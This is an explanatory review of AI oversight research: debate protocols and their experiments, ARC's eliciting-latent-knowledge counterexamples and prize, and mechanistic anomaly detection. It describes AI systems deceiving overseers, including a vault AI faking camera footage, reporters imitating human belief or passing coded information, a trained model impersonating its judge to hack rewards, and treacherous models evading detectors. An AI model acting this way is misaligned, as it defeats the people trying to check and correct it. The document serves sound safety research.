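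When ρ is small, Bob can't be badly wrong about the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, then one of its own subclaims that Bob has wrong, and so on. Eventually Bob must either give an accurate estimate that contradicts his earlier one or have the human judge check his error in the last round. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so his loss at that point outweighs anything he gained earlier.

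Alice loses even when she is right if she has only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs on the side of safety. Stability also turned out to be hard to define. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the main theorem was wrong under the original definition. The 2026 version includes their fix and lists them as authors.

### Barnes's reply

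Barnes admired the mathematics of the 2025 version but found its title a bit misleading, and she did not think it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She did not think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had started from. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, meaning the difficulty of telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

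The 2020 physics debates support her view. The honest arguments in those debates could depend on differences of about one percentage point, which makes them unstable, so prover-estimator debate would reject them. The proof that a primality test is reliable is also unstable, because every lemma in it must hold.

The protocol's defenders replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that they threatened only completeness, and that those people should change their minds significantly even if Barnes had no need to. This is a fair point. The 2020 team could find no feature that reliably identified an obfuscated argument, so a cautious judge would have had to reject nearly every long argument. Under the new rules, nobody has to recognise an obfuscated argument, because making one no longer brings any advantage. But the defenders acknowledged that they had not shown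 whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and the protocol's value depends on that.

### Spot checks, and a limit on them

The three researchers who repaired the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob makes random spot checks instead of estimating probabilities.

Their example is an AI system that does social science research. Alice, defending its work, says a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and Alice says 400 of them are correct and support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, the true number is at most 300, so at least 100 of her 400 must be bad. Bob picks one of the 400 at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of hitting a bad one. Ten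 such checks would expose her about 94% of the time, even if Bob has no idea beforehand which papers are bad.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support her. A single bad paper among those 50 would overturn her majority, and checking one at random has only a 1/50 chance of finding it. To be sure, Bob would have to check all 50.

The protocol forbids delicate arguments of this kind. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows by calculation that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, a human judges the claim they have reached.

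The calculation measures fractional block sensitivity, a concept from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. The measure assumes that Bob chooses the best possible odds for his spot check, and that a liar who knows those odds hides the errors as well as possible while still changing the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is one divided by Bob's chance of hitting an error. It is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim, 50 when 50 out of 99 do, and 100 for an argument of 100 necessary steps. For a correct argument, it equals the smallest ρ that works in prover-estimator debate.

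Low sensitivity helps when an argument has many layers. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three layers, one run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 runs catch it 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole bottom layer would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, but it works for exactly the same class of problems. The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers Bob's average success over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on what Alice does. In the newer protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

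Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do much better on this class if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to find out what a person would say about a claim is to ask. In their proof, Bob is honest, and he and the judge can see the whole tree of claims and question Alice freely. With a sensitivity of ρ at each of d layers, they still need on the order of ρ^d human judgements, including any that Bob consults for himself. However they choose what to check, there is always some set of claims that they rarely check and that would overturn the conclusion if false. Unless they check one of those claims, everything they see is the same whether the conclusion is true or false.

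*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes the opponent, so a single prover has to convince the verifier. One part of the result covers computations that stay correct when a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, a condition that Li and colleagues show implies low sensitivity. The other part requires the human answers to follow an algebraic pattern, which real judgements presumably do not.

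The lower bound leaves some ways forward. Older results about interactive proofs go much further because those proofs use the inner workings of whatever they check. For human judgement, that would mean something like reading the code that implements it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a milder departure from the black-box assumption would help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Nobody has found the similar protocol Barnes had hoped for, which would accept a long and fragile argument if the debaters had a quick way to tell which part of it would be wrong.

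### What the experiments tested

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online as judges for five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

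Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about. When, for comparison, a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The stronger AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add less.

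Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, and Barnes's team had wanted more than 90%. The new experiment also provides little evidence about long arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because they required specialist knowledge, and that they involved no multi-step reasoning.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder tasks, with 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, but showed no benefit in the other two. The score weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, and most of the gain came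 from rejecting wrong solutions.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critique. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the share in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge started summarising the critic's opinion instead.

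The critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement, and the judges reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. If one short criticism is enough to settle a case, the flaw was not hard to find. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol.

Neither of these studies trained the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and a weaker Gemini judge on competition-style mathematics. They tested whether debate would reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to measure when the judge was being fooled.

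Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and it did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy no longer collapsed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

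In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap its criticisms at 150 words. Even with the cap, the critic sometimes quibbled over ambiguous wording, much as the dishonest human debaters had in 2020. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. They think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

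This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it does not bear on obfuscated arguments either. The critic spoke once, Alice replied only in some runs, and the debate never proceeded through layers of subclaims. A direct test would have to measure how often judges accept long false arguments whose flaws the debaters cannot locate, and how often they accept honest arguments that look similar.

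In the exchange with Barnes, the protocol's defenders conceded that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and said they hoped to build datasets that would reveal it. In one proposed dataset, debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof that the book doesn't use, and the honest one would have to rely on intuition about which proof is more natural. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of very high reliability. Experiments that only look for a significant improvement over a baseline need many judgements, which pushes researchers towards shallow debates that cost less to run.

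### What remains of the 2020 verdict

A judge can still rely only on short or robust arguments, as Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The later theory gives an exact measure of robustness and shows how to use it through many layers of argument. The lower bound makes the limit look firmer than it did in 2020, at least for protocols that can only question people and record their answers.

How much this matters depends on which questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are mostly not stable, since one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the rest. Claims that rest on many studies, or on many pieces of evidence in a legal case, suit debate better because they can survive a few errors.

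Barnes worried most about expert intuition, and stability alone does not solve that problem. A model's learned sense that one physics method tends to work better than another can be very stable, since a few misremembered problems would not change it. But both new protocols also require the honest debater to be able to give the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, so a model that retained the lesson but not the individual problems would still lose the debate.

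## What did the counterexamples to eliciting latent knowledge show?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found, for every training strategy they could think of, a plausible case in which the model's answers would match what people already believed instead of the model's latent knowledge. They said at the time that they had not found a reason why every possible strategy must fail.

Christiano set up ARC in 2021, after his work on debate. ARC wanted to train a model to directly report what it knows, even where nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem, known as ELK, and worked through nine strategies for solving it.

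### The vault and the diamond

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. The system uses a predictor, a model that predicts the camera footage that would follow from recent footage and a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

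Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and another might feed the camera a false picture. In both cases the predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve. The owner could install more cameras, but the system would then search for plans that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on an arms race between people and their own AI.

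The predictor seems to have information about the tampering, since otherwise it could not correctly predict what the camera will show afterwards. If people could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. So the developers add a reporter, an extra part that answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state.

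The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper only in ways that anyone can spot. The developers reward correct answers and hope the reporter will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues tested this hope on an imaginary case in which the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Each node comes with probabilities, so anyone who learns some of the facts can work out how likely the others are. This is called inference.

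The human's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for each point in space, recording what is there, and no node for the diamond's location.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and gives its location in human terms. The human simulator takes only the footage and actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

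Both reporters answer correctly when nothing happens to the diamond and when a robber carries it off in full view of the camera. Their answers differ only if someone swaps the diamond for a fake that no person could detect. In that case, the direct translator outputs "gone" and the human simulator outputs "safe". The training data contains no such cases because people can label only what they understand, so the two reporters give the same answers on all of it and get the same scores.

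If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside. They saw many plausible ways to reduce labelling errors, but the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledged that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. It argued that an honest reporter for a messy system should also work on a simple one, so a strategy that fails on Bayes nets is suspect. It also expressed doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train.

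### The builder-breaker game

Christiano and colleagues treated their research as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases where they fail. One person can play both sides. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on easy questions.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, such as a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets.
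3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, and may demand more detail in order to find a contradiction in it.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another case or the builder with another strategy. Both may be vague to save time, as long as they could be more precise if challenged.

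To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A predictor that swaps the diamond for a fake and then says the diamond is in the room meets all three conditions. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would not be a good counterexample, because people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond.

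The breaker does not have to show that the case is likely. Christiano and colleagues accepted this worst-case standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also thought that the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried them.

They hoped the game would end with either the builder finding a strategy that seemed to work on paper and was ready for experiments, or the breaker finding a single case that defeated every strategy they could think of and undermined their intuition that the problem ought to be solvable.

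### Strategies that improve the data

The builder's first improvement is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching and then says what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The direct translator then answers correctly, but a reporter that imitates the observer does not.

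The breaker replies with a better human simulator that checks for all 100 weaknesses. This simulator matches the direct translator on every example the operator can create, but it still fails if the vault's AI corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a physical effect in transistors that no human knows about.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more about the world. Debate and iterated amplification were meant to make such assistants trustworthy, and Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both methods would work. By then Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both methods worked.

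The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. Developers train the predictor by this method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its predictions. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system. Within that limit, the assistants might never teach people everything the predictor has learned.

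The third idea is imitative generalisation, the method Barnes had described to Filan. Developers would search for the changes to the human's Bayes net that let people make the best predictions. People would then adopt the new net and use it to label harder examples.

But the best net for making predictions might not contain nodes such as "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the footage perfectly without being able to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues called this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. They compared it to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. The code might contain every fact about the diamond, but someone would still have to work out which part of it corresponds to a diamond.

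The researchers did not think finding the right match was hopeless. Recognising it might be much quicker than discovering the laws of the simulation, and it might be obviously correct once found. But they could not describe a procedure for recognising it that would work for every net. If they trained a reporter to find a match that gave good answers, they might get the human simulator again.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to focus on this problem of matching concepts, which it called ontology identification. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC later advised that better data alone was unlikely to solve ELK, and that a training strategy would probably also have to account for how the reporter works internally.

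### Strategies that favour the honest reporter

When two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can still favour one by adding a penalty that depends on how a reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

Penalising complexity might favour the honest direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker replies that this dictionary can be longer than the model it translates into.

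Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their example, people in this world can see only how many cells are alive in each large block. They think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, is more complex than the human simulator.

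**Computation time.** The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to do a person's reasoning from scratch. But looking things up also takes a lot of computation if the predictor is big enough. If the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes, answering almost any question might require reading and combining a great many of them, and imitating a person could easily take less computation.

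This counterexample left the builder more hope than the earlier ones. Some reasoning problems are so hard that they have no shortcut, and a clever set of questions might force the human simulator to solve them while the direct translator read off the answers. Encrypted messages would not work, because they could defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues had no suitable set of questions but could not rule one out.

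The builder penalises reporters for depending on "downstream" variables, meaning results that the predictor reaches late. A predictor may work out events in order, first what happens to the diamond and later what the camera shows, which makes the footage downstream of the theft. An honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out the theft, while a human simulator would have to wait for the footage.

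The breaker imagines a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can tell what people will believe therefore finishes before the honest reporter.

**Working with many predictors.** The direct translator would produce gibberish if the predictor's internal workings changed, whereas the human simulator would work with any predictor that represented footage in the same way. The builder therefore penalises working with many predictors. But the human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is easy if the predictor is easy to describe, as a vast simulation built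 from a few physical laws would be.

**Consistency checks.** A human simulator answers each question separately to sound convincing, so its answers might be inconsistent. Suppose the vault's system stops a robber 1% of the time, and a pattern of memory access leads to undetectable tampering 49% of the time. People can see the pattern but don't understand it, and they put the chance of tampering at 1%. When the pattern occurs, the footage shows a safe diamond about half the time.

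The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the system stopped the robber. The human simulator has to account for all the reassuring footage, and the two explanations seem equally likely to a human, so it gives each about a 25% chance. It gives almost no chance of both happening together, although unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. This pattern suggests that the reporter is generating explanations for the footage instead of describing what happened.

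The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until they looked consistent. It would need to know where human expectations are wrong, but might not have to run the whole predictor to find out. A model twice the size of the human's could be enough, even if the predictor were a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give the honest reporter a large advantage.

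### The 2022 prize

ARC opened the game to the public in January 2022 and offered winners between $5,000 and $50,000 each. Entrants could win without solving ELK by proposing a strategy that would force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the imagined world that a strategy had to handle. For instance, the predictor could be arbitrarily larger than the human's model but have a shorter description, and tampering could leave no trace that any later action would reveal. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, the contest was mostly meant to find potential recruits for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu.

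Some ideas had arrived before the contest, including one from David Dalrymple, who received $5,000 retroactively. The Alignment Research Center responded to several of these ideas in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One was to show the human judges readings from extra sensors that the predictor had never had to predict. But a human simulator could predict those readings too.

Another idea was to detect invisible tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. The counterexample was an AI that first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions then leads to no tampering, so there is no similar plan with tampering that people could notice.

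*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, from 30 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the final figures of 197 proposals received, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 awarded. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an idea it had not considered that was either especially promising or needed a new idea to break.

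The most popular prizewinning idea, listed for 16 people or teams, was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should carry more useful information than imitations of human belief. But a reporter can also pass on information in code, for example by inventing details about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Entrants proposed ways to remove obvious codes. ARC could imagine some situations in which a subtler code would survive, but it was not sure that a reporter could always compute one, and it counted the assumption that it could as an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

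Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed penalising reporters that changed their answers abruptly when the world had changed only slightly. For example, a robber might put up a false screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second and so on, so that by the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Much the same thing happens to the diamond in the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state but greatly changes the world it describes.

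ARC broke the other prizewinning families as follows:

- Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it may need less to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth. If the developers choose in advance, they may leave out what an honest answer needs, because a predictor need not store a given kind of fact in a fixed place.
- Compress the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but no longer reveals the footage. The most efficient compression may itself involve simulating human beliefs, although ARC was not sure that this was computationally feasible.
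- Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then see whether its other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could treat the change as a coded instruction and describe whatever a person would expect to follow from it.
- Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each honest reporter needs only a small update. At some point the predictor may start using a completely new way of modelling the world, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part than to extend the translation.
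- Let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons with the human's model, in the hope that it will have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. It could instead describe a fictional room containing a computer that is running whatever calculation it wants done.

Most of the honourable mentions failed against counterexamples that were already on ARC's list or that used simple codes. For example, some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's state, but a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers.

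Some of the ideas were new to ARC, but most entrants explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy answer. It is weaker evidence than 197 independent attempts would be, because the entrants could already see from a long report which ideas looked promising.

### From failed strategies to a general obstacle

Most of these failures happen because the human's model is limited in size, while the predictor can be as large as the breaker likes. If a penalty grows with the difficulty of translating the predictor's knowledge, the breaker can enlarge the predictor until honest translation is penalized more than imitating the human. This is a good reason to expect any simple penalty on size or speed to fail in the worst case.

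It is not an impossibility proof, because a strategy could rely on something other than the reporter's size or speed, or on questions that become harder for the human simulator as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about comparing the reasons reporters give consistent answers. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is coherent, while the human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that fits. The researchers admitted that they could not yet define a "reason" in this sense.

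No one had shown that all of the breaker's assumptions could hold at once. *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited entrants to argue that some of the nine features were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC also defined success only informally, because it had no precise account of what it means for a model to know something. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, one of the researchers said this did not yet matter because the existing strategies failed so clearly, but acknowledged that the counterexamples might have unrecognised problems.

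*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that the failures it describes are possible, without saying how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues thought the baseline strategy of training on easy questions might work well in practice.

They also described how they would use the defeated strategies if someone suddenly gave them a powerful AI. They would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and reject an action if any of them reported tampering. This would work if at least one reporter detected each problem. They thought it could plausibly cope with mismatched concepts, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to run search or learning processes internally.

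### The forecast for 2022

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about the agenda. They wrote that there was not yet much reason to believe they were stuck or faced an insurmountable obstacle. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any penalty that favored the direct translator. Several of their techniques now seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty. If there was one, they did not think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it.

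They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be significantly closer to solving ELK or to understanding clearly what makes it difficult. Christiano was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

After the contest, Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about a third. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick, but he still saw rapid progress and nothing like a core obstruction. ARC kept the goal and turned to formalising the presumption of independence, a problem in the theory of uncertain reasoning that it considered central to ELK.

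## What did ARC do after the counterexamples, and has it worked?

After the ELK contest, ARC stopped looking for a training penalty that would favour the honest reporter. It instead tried to explain why a model behaves as it does, so that a program could detect when the same behaviour has a different cause. This work has produced methods that predict the average output of some untrained networks using far less compute than running them. ARC still cannot do this as well for trained networks with a few hundred parameters, and it has no algorithm for detecting an unusual cause.

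### From honest reporters to explanations

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original ELK report, keeps the example of the diamond and the cameras but proposes a different approach. ARC would find out why the cameras normally show a diamond, then check in each new case whether that reason still applies.

Suppose the vault has two cameras. Over a large set of trusted test runs, the predictor predicts that each camera will show the diamond 90% of the time. If the two predictions were independent, both cameras would show it in 81% of runs, but both show it in 90%. A search of the predictor's internals might find a single quantity that feeds into both predictions. Accounting for it raises the expected figure to 90%.

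A heuristic explanation is an argument, not necessarily a proof, from a model's internal structure that makes its behaviour unsurprising. Its estimate starts from the presumption that things are unrelated and changes when someone points out a connection.

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the explanation to new cases. Suppose the predictor again expects both cameras to show the diamond, but this time the shared quantity has the value it normally has when the pedestal is empty. Something else must be making the cameras agree, perhaps a fake video feed, so the detector raises an alarm. Nobody needs to know that the quantity stands for the diamond's location. This makes the idea attractive after so many failed attempts to match the predictor's concepts with human ones. ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation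 could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

In the discussion under his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano said he prefers explanations because they are supposed to capture what a model is computing, and so what it would do in situations that never arose in training. Developers who score only a model's behaviour in training are betting that it will generalise well. The ELK penalties on a reporter's size or speed added a measure of how much it computed, but not of what it computed.

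### Tests on real language models

Other researchers tried simpler ways of reading a model's knowledge. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which doesn't require correct answers for training. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity on both versions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to turn each recording into a score between 0 and 1.

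If the probe gives "yes" a score of p and "no" a score of q, training minimises (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)². The first term pushes the two scores to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes the smaller score towards zero, so that the probe can't give every answer 0.5. On average, the probes answered questions about four percentage points more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

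Many things besides truth have this pattern. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that a probe can satisfy both conditions perfectly while tracking an arbitrary feature of the question. For example, it could score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 for every question about sport, and the reverse for every other question. The same problem appeared in their experiments. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes often learned to tell the two words apart. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes could learn to predict that opinion. This closely resembles the human simulator, which reports what a person believes instead of what is true.

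Probes trained on correct answers did better. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The models could demonstrably answer correctly but sometimes didn't. The researchers trained probes on prompts where the model was truthful and tested them on prompts containing Bob's name. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

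These results support Christiano and colleagues' guess that training on easy questions might work well in practice. But nothing in the quirky models' training rewarded hiding information from a probe, and people knew the right answers even to the harder questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also used quirky models to test anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained detectors to flag cases in which a model's internal activity differed substantially from that in training. The detectors identified these cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses. The mixed results count only slightly against ARC's more ambitious plan, because these detectors looked for unusual activity without explaining the usual activity.

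### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi worked on the plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. In spring 2025 he published three posts on the obstacles. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, and said ARC usually put it at 10–20%. ARC recommended the posts to its readers.

Matolcsi's biggest fear about finding explanations was that some facts have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to include that as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it won't reveal when a model behaves nicely only to avoid suspicion. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

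Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything about a computation and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about data from the outside world, preferring the simplest facts that suffice. For example, an explanation could assume that one name follows another, which is a simple fact, but it should avoid assuming that a particular model always behaves nicely, because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

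Another obstacle was deciding how to use limited computing power. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. Christiano answered that the program no longer has to choose. He said it should capture all the structure that training put into the model and leave the remaining detail to a separate calculation, which becomes more precise the longer it runs. He acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

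Models also act through tools and people. The normal explanation for the food on a shop's shelves is that the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. A similar explanation for the diamond on camera is that "the vault's AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond", which is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the footage. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would allow the first explanation and forbid the second. Christiano agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, nobody can be sure the new one is aligned. He said only that ARC's methods might help the first AI align its successor.

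Anomaly detection can raise false alarms because harmless events can also be new. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) imagined a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and a loyal AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set off the alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, but agreed that they needed a way to tell harmless novelty from tampering.

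ARC proposed detecting tampering by deleting some of the AI's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. If the AI is faking the footage and half its actions are deleted, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond, deleting half its actions might let a robber take it, but the cameras would still agree. The test fails if the robber also tampers with the cameras. An honest AI that carries out only half its actions then protects only some of the cameras, so their pictures conflict and the test wrongly flags the AI for tampering. ARC had no solution to this.

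A treacherous model could also evade the detector if it behaved well in training and later betrayed its developers for the same reason, to gain power. If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly, the detector gives constant false alarms, but if it is defined broadly, the detector misses the betrayal. Matolcsi did not see why a definition that avoids both problems had to exist.

ARC's other intended use for explanations was low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to show up in tests. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) describes ARC's first experiments, which estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token, or piece of text. ARC's own method extrapolated from the model's internal activity, but it did worse than importance sampling, as Matolcsi (2025) pointed out in *Low Probability Estimation*.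 Importance sampling is an established technique that tries more of the inputs likely to cause the event, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

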